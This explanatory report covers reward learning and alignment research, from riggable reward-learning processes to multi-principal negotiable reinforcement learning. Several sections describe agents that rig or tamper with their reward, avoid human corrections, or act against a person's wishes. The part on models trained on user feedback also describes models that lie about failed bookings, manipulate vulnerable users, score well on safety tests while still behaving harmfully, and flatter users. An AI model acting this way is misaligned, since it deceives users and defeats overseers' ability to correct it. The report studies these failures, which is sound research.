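The client had a colour in mind before the decorator called, so his answer could only reveal it. In a different case, a child asks a parent what career to pursue and takes the answer as final. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to study an agent that learns its reward function while maximizing it.

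The child has two candidate reward functions, one for a career as a banker and one for a career as a doctor. She asks either her mother or her father, and the answer determines which function is hers. Bankers earn reward more easily, so her score is 10 if she hears "banker" and 1 if she hears "doctor", whichever parent she asked. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", her best policy is to ask her mother. She learns nothing new from the answer, but she has chosen her own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

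### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

A *reward-learning process* is a rule that turns the agent's history (everything it does and observes) into probabilities over reward functions. P(R | h) is the probability the process assigns to reward function R after the complete history h. The unknown fact f is how each parent would answer if asked.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if it only reveals facts about the environment, which the agent's actions cannot change. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | f) of each reward function given each fact, such that

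P(R | h) = Σ P(R | f) P(f | h)

for every reward function and every history. The sum runs over facts, and P(f | h) is the agent's belief after updating by Bayes' rule.

A process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function it ends up with. Let R̄(h) = Σ P(R | h) R be the average reward function after history h, and let P(h | π) be the probability of that history under policy π. The process is *unriggable* if

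Σ P(h | π) R̄(h)

is the same for every policy, both at the outset and after any partial history. With only two candidate functions, this means that no policy can make either of them more likely.

The child follows the same rule in every case, but her prior belief about the answers determines which definition her learning process meets.

| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from her mother | Chance of "banker" from her father | Learning process |
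|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, with even odds on each career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If her parents agree, there is a fact about which career they both favour, and either parent's answer reveals it.

If their answers are independent, no such fact exists. One possibility is that her mother would say "banker" and her father would say "doctor". If the child asks her mother and hears "banker", this possibility is still open and the banker's function is certainly hers, so the fixed probability of the banker's function given this possibility must be 1. If she asks her father instead and hears "doctor", the possibility is still open but the doctor's function is certainly hers, so the same probability must be 0,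 which is a contradiction.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect its actions to move its belief about a fixed fact in a particular direction, so it can't expect them to move a reward function that depends only on such facts either.

### Giving up reward for certain

Suppose asking the mother now costs 1 under both reward functions, and the child still knows what each parent will say.

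| Policy | Banker's function | Doctor's function | Function she ends up with | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Ask her father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking her father scores 1 more than asking her mother under both reward functions. She still asks her mother, because she then scores 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor.

A commenter under *why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a more alarming example, in which an assistant can either give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns a reward function that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Both functions rate asking 2 higher than giving, but the assistant gives the heroin because that scores 5 under the function it then learns,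 while asking scores only 1.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy π′ *sacrifices reward with certainty* to a policy π if, for every reward function the process could select, every outcome possible under π is better than every outcome possible under π′. The comparison can also start after a particular history. The decorator's policy of calling first scored worse on average under each reward function taken alone, but it did not sacrifice reward with certainty, because painting the wall the right colour is better than leaving it alone.

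Suppose the agent cannot influence the fact that determines its reward function. Then no belief about that fact can make it optimal to follow a policy π′ that sacrifices reward with certainty from the start. Whatever the fact is, it selects some reward function R, and every outcome that the alternative policy π could produce scores higher on R than any outcome that π′ could produce. So π strictly dominates π′, which rules out π′ under every belief, as with a single bet. If the sacrifice starts only after some history h, the agent can raise its expected reward by following π′ until h and then switching to π, under any belief that gives h a positive probability.

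### The reward function such an agent does maximize

The child who asks her mother is still maximizing something. Armstrong and colleagues write it as a composite reward function,

R*(h) = Σ P(R | h) R(h),

which scores each history with the reward function that the process selects after that same history. Here it is 9 for asking her mother and 1 for asking her father. This is an ordinary reward function over histories, and under it asking her mother is uniquely optimal.

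The proof above covers only the functions that the child might learn and their averages. The composite is not one of these, because it makes asking her father worse by 8, while all of them make it better by exactly 1. If the reward function can be anything, every policy is optimal for some reward, as with the walker who did the opposite of what the forecast suggested. So calling a policy "never optimal" means that no reward in a particular class makes it optimal.

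We also can't tell from the composite reward whether the learning process was riggable. A child born with a 9 to 1 preference for talking to her mother would behave the same way and would be doing nothing wrong. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judge the learning process rather than the agent's behaviour or its composite reward.

### When riggable learning leads to sacrifice

Two results in the paper link rigging to sacrifice. Proposition 6 is:

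*If a learning process is unriggable, a policy that maximizes its expected reward never sacrifices reward with certainty.*

The proof is short if the policy can't change the probability q(R) of ending up with each reward function R. Suppose π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to π. For each R, we can pick a threshold g(R) below every score possible under π and above every score possible under π′. Then the expected reward is above Σ q(R) g(R) for π and below it for π′, so π′ is not optimal.

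The definition of unriggable fixes only the average reward function, but the paper's proof assumes that the thresholds can be averaged in the same way. This assumption can fail when two different pairs of reward functions have the same average. In a hypothetical example, the agent goes left or right, then a fair coin is flipped, and the agent's direction and the coin flip together determine its reward function.

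| Function | Selected after | Left, heads | Left, tails | Right, heads | Right, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | Left, heads | 0 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| R₂ | Left, tails | 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| R₃ | Right, heads | 5 | 5 | 4 | −6 |
| R₄ | Right, tails | 5 | 5 | −6 | 4 |

The average of R₁ and R₂ equals the average of R₃ and R₄, so the process is unriggable. The agent scores 0 for going left and 4 for going right, so it goes right, even though left is better under all four reward functions however the coin lands. Proposition 6 therefore needs the stronger condition that the policy can't change the probability of any individual reward function. With only two candidate functions, as in the career example, this condition is equivalent to unriggability.

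Theorem 7 is:

*A learning process is riggable exactly when, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.*

A relabelling replaces each reward function with another but leaves the rest of the process unchanged. For example, asking the mother still selects the first function, whatever that function now rewards. The relabelling must also replace the average of two functions with the average of their replacements.

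Relabelling is necessary in the theorem because a riggable process does not always lead to a sacrifice. In the original career example, asking either parent is worth 10 under the banker's function and 1 under the doctor's, so the child gives up nothing by asking her mother. A sacrifice occurs if we replace the banker's function with one that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the doctor's with one that gives −1 and 0. The child now asks her mother and scores 1 instead of 0, although asking her father is better by 1 under both functions. The general proof uses the same numbers for any two actions that lead to different expected reward functions. The proof of the other direction relies on Proposition 6, so it needs the same stronger condition.

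### Manipulating an unriggable process

An agent can manipulate a process even when it can't change the probability of any reward function. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. If it plays white, its reward function gives 1 when white wins and 0 otherwise. If it plays black, the function gives 1 when white does not win and 0 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each function has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap because it can then get the reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

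The condition fixes how often each reward function comes up, but not which side the agent is playing at the time. In an uninfluenceable process, the coin would have to determine the function whatever the agent did. Here, heads selects one function if the agent leaves the process alone and the other if it makes the swap.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse to the rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. If we can enlarge the set of possible facts and introduce new reward functions, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same optimal policies. Suppose the child's parents answer independently, and let B be the banker's reward function and D the doctor's. The equivalent process gives the child 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say "banker", 1.5D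 − 0.5B if both would say "doctor", and the average of B and D if they would disagree. Once her mother has said "banker", her father is equally likely to give either answer, so the expected function is B, as in the original process.

So even the agent that loses at chess on purpose is optimal under some belief about facts it cannot influence. But the construction assumes two separate facts about the coin, how it would land after a swap and how it would land without one. It also includes reward functions with negative weights, which nobody intended the agent to have.

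### Learning what the reward would have been

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximize the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence which function that is. If we tell it to maximize the one that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the function itself. They propose instead that we tell it to maximize the function that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if we had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

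Formally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines the probability of each reward function given each fact as

P(R | f) = Σ P(h | π₀, f) P(R | h),

where the sum runs over complete histories. The agent then maximizes the reward function that the original process would have selected if the agent had followed π₀. Its actual policy can reveal information about that function but can't change it.

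### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues compared this counterfactual agent with a standard one on a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts one step from its father and two steps from its mother. A pile of money one step north is worth 10 under the banker's function, and a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 under the doctor's. Every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both functions. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer is final. If it asks nobody, the process gives each function a probability of 1/2.

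The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk to its mother, so its correct reward function was the one she would name. Armstrong and colleagues also used her answer to compute the true reward of the standard agent, whose nominal reward comes from the function its own learning process selects. They trained both agents by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, and ran the training 1,000 times for each setup.

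| Parents' answers | Standard agent's best policy | Nominal reward | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask its mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Ask its father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, even odds | Ask its father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

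In the first setup, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, while the standard agent spends four extra turns asking her, because only her spoken answer raises the probability of the banker's function to 1. Going straight to the money earns 0.4 more reward under either reward function, so the standard agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

In the second setup, the agent avoids asking because it knows that either parent would say "doctor", which would leave it with at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, the money counts for half of 10, or 5.

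In the third, the agent asks its father because he is closer. Half the time his answer differs from the mother's, and the agent then gets −0.3 under the reward function the mother would have named.

The true reward figures assume that the mother is the authority. If the father's answer were correct in the third setup, the standard agent's true reward would be 5.2, and the agent that does as the mother says would average 2.25. The runs show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies, but they don't show which parent is right.

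### Costs of the counterfactual remedy

The designer has to choose the default policy, and this choice can determine the reward function, as it did when walking to the mother meant that her answer decided the reward. The agent must also predict what would have happened under that policy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, think it can learn to do this if the user's updates follow stable causal patterns, but warn that this may take a lot of computation. They also point out that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. For example, a correction could have no effect if the user made it because of something the agent had just done.

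Preventing rigging also conflicts with human control more generally. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

Their paper also describes an algebraic way to turn a riggable process into an unriggable one. Suppose one action always selects the reward function R, and another selects R or R′ by a fair coin flip. With the first action as the default, the adjusted process gives the agent 1.5R − 0.5R′ if the coin selects R, and the average of R and R′ if it selects R′. Both actions now lead to R on average, but when the coin selects R, the agent gains reward by doing badly on R′.

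### Reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues study agents that can interfere with the program that computes their reward. In their main example, the designers want an agent to push diamonds into a goal area, but its program rewards rocks instead. A user corrects the program if the agent visits her, and the agent can also change the program's settings by stepping on certain squares. An agent that maximizes the total reward it receives will make the program reward both rocks and diamonds, and then collect both.

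An agent could instead evaluate its plans with its current reward function. If it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user or tamper with the settings, and it collects diamonds as intended.

The commenter with the heroin example suggested much the same thing, that the agent should choose by its current estimate of the reward function and update only afterwards. If the assistant initially weights the two functions equally, giving the heroin is worth 2 and asking is worth 4, so it asks. But such an agent assigns no value to learning about its reward. In the gridworld it would go straight to the money for an expected 4.9, even when its parents agree and asking first is worth 5.2.

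Another design treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. This agent visits the user as soon as possible. But it never observes the intended reward, so the designer must specify how the user's corrections relate to it. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should accept. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with a reason to learn more about its task may do so by unwelcome means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

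### When the agent can change what a person wants

All these designs assume that there is a correct reward function for the agent to learn. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider people whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI system does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently wants the system never to show him any, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to show him more. No policy is optimal under both his current reward function and the one he would have as a believer.

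Unlike the child, a system that converts Bob doesn't sacrifice reward under every function it might learn, because Bob approves once he is a believer. Dominance therefore can't rule out converting him. Carroll and colleagues note that adding Bob's state of mind to the description of the environment doesn't help, since the designer must still decide which of his opinions counts. They also point out that the same numbers fit a different story in which the change seems desirable.

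Each obvious choice has a drawback. If the system scores every step by Bob's opinion at the time, it loses 100 for the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each later one, so converting him gives it a net gain if there are more than two steps. If it scores every step by his final opinion, it has a reason to convert him even if there is only one step. If it scores every step by his initial opinion and he starts as a believer, it will keep him a believer, and convert him again if he changes his mind.

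A system that follows a person's initial opinion can also change his preferences in a way he will regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial wishes encourages him to become a poet and remain one, although by his own later judgement he loses 10 units of reward per step.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans is not a reliable solution. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a person's reward function can change once and never change back. They prove that a system scored by the person's current opinion will influence that change if it plans far enough ahead and can sustain a higher average reward afterwards. But a recommender that plans only one step ahead also has a reason to choose clickbait, which pleases users at first and then makes them distrust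 its recommendations.

One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare uses a form of dominance. It allows a policy only if the policy does at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have, then excludes any allowed policy that another allowed policy weakly dominates. This protects Bob but leaves inaction as the only policy in his case. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

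### Evidence from models trained on user feedback

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings could influence the source of its reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly retraining a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. When a booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When users asked for support with drug use or violence and rated supportive replies highly, the model learned to encourage them.

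In a further experiment, only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and treated the others normally. Adding safety examples to training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

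The closest parallel to rigged learning is a setting in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic and that their simulated feedback does not represent most real users' feedback.

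In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's replies would receive a heart emoji from users, as about 0.1% did. They then trained a language model to score well on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. In a live test with users, the version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Users often sent a heart to end a conversation warmly, and when Han and colleagues pushed the training too far, the model began closing its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The experiment shows that a model can learn what earns approval, but it doesn't show that the model changed what users wanted. Han and colleagues trained the reward model on past reactions, so the language model could exploit the reward model's errors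 during training but couldn't change it.

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. In a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become insincerely supportive. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This early assessment covers several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

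Training on feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding of sycophancy in models that had not been trained on feedback, though the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models. It also cites tests of 11 models on the ELEPHANT benchmark, in which the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. The preference datasets that developers use to train such models rewarded this kind of agreement.

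## Serving two people who disagree about the facts

Alice and Ben share a robot that will hand out a cake tomorrow, once it has seen the weather. Each of them values getting the whole cake at 1 and half of it at 0.5. Neither cares about the weather. Alice thinks rain is 90% likely, and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither wants to change their mind.

We judge a policy by its expected reward for each person, using that person's own beliefs and reward function. The payoff vector now has one entry per person instead of one per fact. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy, including any mixture, gives both people a higher expected reward.

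| Policy | Worth to Alice | Worth to Ben | Average under any shared belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice if it rains, Ben if it is dry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ben if it rains, Alice if it is dry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Always Alice | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first policy is in effect a bet on the weather. Each person expects to win, so the bet is worth 0.9 to each, while an even split is worth 0.5. The bet is Pareto-optimal because no policy's two entries add up to more than 1.8.

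The last column gives each policy's score for a robot that has a single belief about rain and weights Alice and Ben equally. The robot gives away one cake whatever the weather, so every policy scores 0.5. If Alice's weight w is above 1/2, the robot does best by always giving her the cake, which scores w. The bet scores an average of w and 1 − w, weighted by the chances of rain and dry weather, so with a single belief and fixed weights it can at best tie for the highest score.

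Giving the cake to Alice after rain and to Ben after a dry day becomes uniquely optimal if the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the weather that occurred. If the weights start equal, then after rain Alice has 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben has 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice gets the cake. After a dry day the numbers are reversed, so Ben gets it. The robot makes the same choices for any initial weight on Alice between 0.1 and 0.9.

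The cake example comes from Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), where the two people disagree about the tint that the robot's sensors will report. Half a cake is worth 20 to either person and a whole cake 30, so splitting it produces more total value. Each person values the bet at 27 and the split at 20. A robot with fixed weights gives the whole cake to one person if that person's weight is above 2/3, and otherwise splits it. At exactly 2/3, it could use the tint to break the tie, but the other person would still get at most 20, so no fixed weights can reproduce the bet.

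With these rewards, a small disagreement is not worth betting on. If each person is only 60% confident, the bet is worth 18 to each, less than the split. The shifting weights also lead the robot to split the cake, because the better predictor's share rises only to 60%.

### Critch's theorem

Critch proves that every Pareto-optimal policy follows this pattern, however many observations and actions it involves. Let o be the robot's observations so far and a its past actions. P₁(o | a) is the probability the first person assigned to those observations given those actions, and E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] is the reward that person would expect if the robot now did x and then continued with its policy. P₂, E₂ and U₂ are defined the same way for the second person.

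*A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither negative and adding up to 1, such that after every history its next action x maximizes*

w₁ P₁(o | a) E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] + w₂ P₂(o | a) E₂[U₂ | o, a, x].

The proof has three steps.

1. The robot can toss a coin at the start to choose between complete policies, so the achievable payoff vectors fill a convex polygon. If no policy is better for both people, a separating line like the one for the single bet gives weights for which the policy maximizes w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where V₁ and V₂ are its values to the two people. Conversely, a policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto-optimal, since any policy better for both people would have a higher sum.

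2. Now imagine a single agent facing a hidden coin toss. With probability w₁ the world works as the first person believes and the first person's reward function is correct. With probability w₂ the second person is right about the world and has the correct reward function. A policy's expected reward in this problem is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, so the policies that are optimal for this agent are the Pareto-optimal ones.

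3. We can check whether a single agent's policy is optimal by looking at each history separately. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin chose the first person is now proportional to w₁P₁(o | a), and similarly for the second. Multiplying by the expected rewards gives the expression in the theorem.

The hidden coin toss is a fact in this report's sense, and the reward of the agent in the second step depends on it. The outcome "Alice gets the cake" is worth 1 if her model is right and 0 if Ben's is. The robot learns about the coin toss from the weather, and a policy that was at best tied for optimal under fixed weights is now the best response to what it has learned.

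Critch calls this hidden fact a fiction, because Alice doesn't think rain would give her a better claim to the cake. The fiction ties a claim about how the world works to a claim about whose wishes matter. Critch speculates that people who act roughly like such a mixture might feel they are finding answers to moral questions by observing the world.

The initial weights also depend on the scale of each person's rewards, as the probabilities did with the sealed box, so they aren't pure measures of importance either.

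If the two people have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are equal and we can drop them from the expression. The weights then stay fixed, as they should for a group according to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state the theorem for a stricter definition, under which a policy fails if another is better for one person and no worse for the other. A policy that maximizes the weighted sum can fail this definition if one of the weights is zero. Suppose there is also a biscuit that only Ben wants. A robot that gives Ben no weight may throw the biscuit away and still maximize the weighted sum, although giving it to Ben would leave Alice no worse off. In finite problems we can fix this by requiring both weights to be positive, just as an admissible action is optimal under a belief that gives every possibility a positive probability.

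### Priority that outlasts the bet

Suppose a second cake arrives a day later, and the robot must hand it out before seeing that day's weather. If it rained on the first day, Alice's weight is nine times Ben's, so she gets the second cake too. Ben still prefers this policy at the start, because he is 90% sure he will get both cakes. If the two disagree in the same way about every day, ten rainy days in a row make Alice's weight about 3.5 billion times Ben's.

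Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake laid out as a grid. The first person wanted it to reach one goal and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach another goal and believed that moves would fail 20% of the time. When every move did succeed, the agent first headed for the second person's goal, then changed course after eight successes. The first person had been certain of those eight successes, while the second had given them a probability of about 17%.

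A person who is certain of something loses all their influence if it turns out to be false. In the case where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first person had given this zero probability, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward each person would expect during the run in which they lost. The second person's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned towards the other goal, and then fell sharply. The first person's fell as soon as the move failed. Someone whose expected reward has fallen may want to abandon the agreement, but the theorem assumes that they can't.

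It also doesn't determine which weights are fair. A policy that ignores Ben completely can be Pareto-optimal, though Critch notes that nobody would expect Ben to agree to it. People may also exaggerate what they could get without an agreement, or misreport their beliefs.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Ben both want the bet, but they can't both be right about the weather. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that this kind of agreement gives an outsider no reason to endorse what the parties want.

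In Mongin's example, a poor country with old traditions may get a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour, at no cost to itself. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone favours the bridge, but Mongin calls this agreement *spurious unanimity*. He argues that a bare preference isn't a reason, so an observer who wants to respect these people has to look at why they want the bridge. Their reasons conflict, so their agreement doesn't settle whether the bridge is a good idea.

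Mongin also discusses a theorem about an observer who maximizes expected utility, using one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome. If the observer must share every strict preference that everyone else has in common, then under some technical conditions the observer's probabilities or utilities must copy one person's. If the observer must also be indifferent whenever everyone else is, and side with anyone who has a strict preference when nobody has the opposite preference, no such observer exists.

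This result doesn't apply to Critch's robot because the robot's reward depends on the fact, and Mongin's framework excludes such rewards. We can also describe the robot without the hidden coin toss, as an agent that thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. It values giving Alice the cake at 0.9 in the rain and 0.1 on a dry day, and giving it to Ben at 0.1 in the rain and 0.9 on a dry day. Someone who shares Mongin's view would say this only restates the problem, since the weather has no bearing on who deserves cake.

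One possible repair is to respect unanimous preferences only when people agree about both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes. Mongin shows that this avoids the impossibility, but also that people can agree on a probability that their combined evidence contradicts. Suppose two people each draw a white ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, and each sees only their own. Each thinks the number of white balls drawn is only 10% likely to be even, since that would require the other ball to be white too. An observer who hears both opinions can work out that both balls are white, so the number is certainly even.

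If the two people heard each other's opinions, they would reach the same conclusion as the observer. Critch excludes such cases from the theorem by assuming that each person knows the other's beliefs and has already learned what they can from them. Mongin cites Robert Aumann's proof that two people who started with the same prior can't still disagree at that point, so Alice and Ben must have started with different priors. Critch suggests that if the two had not yet learned from each other, one might give up some weight in exchange for what the other knows.

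### A test that excludes bets

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, look for a test that rules out bets but still allows some deals between people who disagree. They compare two trades. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether the price of oil will exceed $100 a barrel. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. The two trades are mathematically the same, but the bet depends on a difference in beliefs, which can be mistaken in a way that tastes can't.

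Their test allows a change only if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone affected prefers the change by their own beliefs.
- There is some single belief under which everyone affected would still prefer it.

Replacing the even split with the bet on rain fails the second condition, because if both people gave rain the probability p, the bet would be worth p to Alice and 1 − p to Ben, two values that can't both exceed 0.5.

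A deal to share risk can pass. Agnes has an idea for a company that would gain $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks success is 90% likely but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks it is only 30% likely, but he doesn't mind risk and puts up the $1 million in return for half of the profit. By his own belief he gains 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million on average, and by hers he would gain more. Both would want the deal if they shared her belief.

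Gilboa and colleagues show that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, the change raises the weighted total of their rewards under at least one possible fact. With equal weights, the bet on rain gives a total of 0.5 whether or not it rains, the same as the split, so it fails the test. A change therefore fails exactly when some planner with fixed weights would find it no better, whichever fact is true.

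But the shared belief may be one that nobody holds. In one of their examples, two investors start with 2 each. A joint venture would leave them with 3 and 0 in the first state of the world, 0 and 3 in the second, and 4 each in the third. One investor is certain of the first state and the other of the second, so both want to go ahead. Their agreement looks like a bet, but it passes the test because both would also invest if they thought the three states equally likely.

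Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong consider only averages of the beliefs that people actually hold. This excludes the venture, because neither investor gives the third state any probability. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if some of the people must be wrong, perhaps all of them are. Gilboa and Samuelson later argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that their own test might be too narrow for people who are not Bayesian.

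### Replies to the objection

One reply is that there is no important difference between the fruit and the oil, because a person's probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of what they prefer, and it makes no sense to call them mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this position is coherent, but answer that people criticize each other's probabilities, and ask experts for better ones, in a way they don't with tastes.

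Mongin's objection also covers more cases than theirs. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks its gain outweighs its loss. Mongin considers this agreement spurious too, although nobody is wrong about the facts. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with swapping apples for bananas has reason to reject this second objection, and can do so while still accepting the objection to bets.

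Critch's papers suggest a more practical answer. Two countries deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together will each judge the plan by their own beliefs. If a policy without implicit bets looks worse to both than one with them, they are more likely to build separate systems and race each other. This explains why the countries might want a bet, but not whether an impartial observer should approve of it. A regulator required to protect whichever side turned out to be wrong could accept Critch's theorem and still forbid the bet.

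Gilboa and colleagues describe another option for decisions that a group has to make together, which is to average people's utilities and, separately, their probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had earlier found that society's preferences take this form if it must respect unanimity only where beliefs don't conflict. A robot that gave Alice and Ben equal weight would then put the chance of rain at 50%. With Critch's rewards, it would split the cake, although both would prefer the bet.

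### Learning what someone wants but not what they believe

Under Critch's rule, the robot evaluates each person's interests using that person's own beliefs. When it serves only one person, it does whatever that person would expect to turn out best. Abram Demski, who also wrote *Complete Class*, defends this idea in *Policy Alignment* and says it came out of a conversation with Critch.

Suppose an AI system has learned someone's utility function perfectly but uses its own beliefs. It considers a plan that is worth 1 if it goes well and −2 if it goes badly. The system thinks the plan has a 90% chance of going well, so it expects 0.7. The person thinks the chance is 10%, so they expect −1.7. If there is no time to settle the question, the system carries out the plan against the person's wishes. Demski grants that a system that knew what people value might have set up safeguards beforehand, because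 people want a say in large decisions about their future.

The same thing can happen with two people. If a robot learned both reward functions in Critch's example, gave them equal weight and used its own belief about the tint, it would always split the cake, whatever that belief was. Alice and Ben would each expect to do better with a different robot.

Demski proposes that the system choose the action with the highest expected utility according to the person's own probabilities. The system would then not need to separate what the person believes from what they want, which it couldn't do from their choices anyway.

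One worry is that people's beliefs are often poor. A commenter asked about a system that has worked out the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how. Buying the ticket would surely help its owner, even if she would object. Demski answers that she should judge the policy of buying tickets whenever the system reaches such a conclusion. She will approve of that policy if she thinks the system is reliable about lotteries. Otherwise, she has no reason to want a system that acts this way, even if it happens to be right this time.

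The commenter took this to mean that a utility function is hard to maximize, and that a system that maximized it well would still be aligned. Demski replied that a system can't see the consequences of its actions in advance, so it always maximizes expected utility under some prior. Even if that prior matched the real world exactly, people would have no reason to trust the system unless it could show them why the prior was right.

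Under Demski's proposal, the system still uses its own beliefs to estimate what the person believes and wants. If it wrongly concludes that she would expect the plan to go well, it will carry out the plan, just as the first system did.
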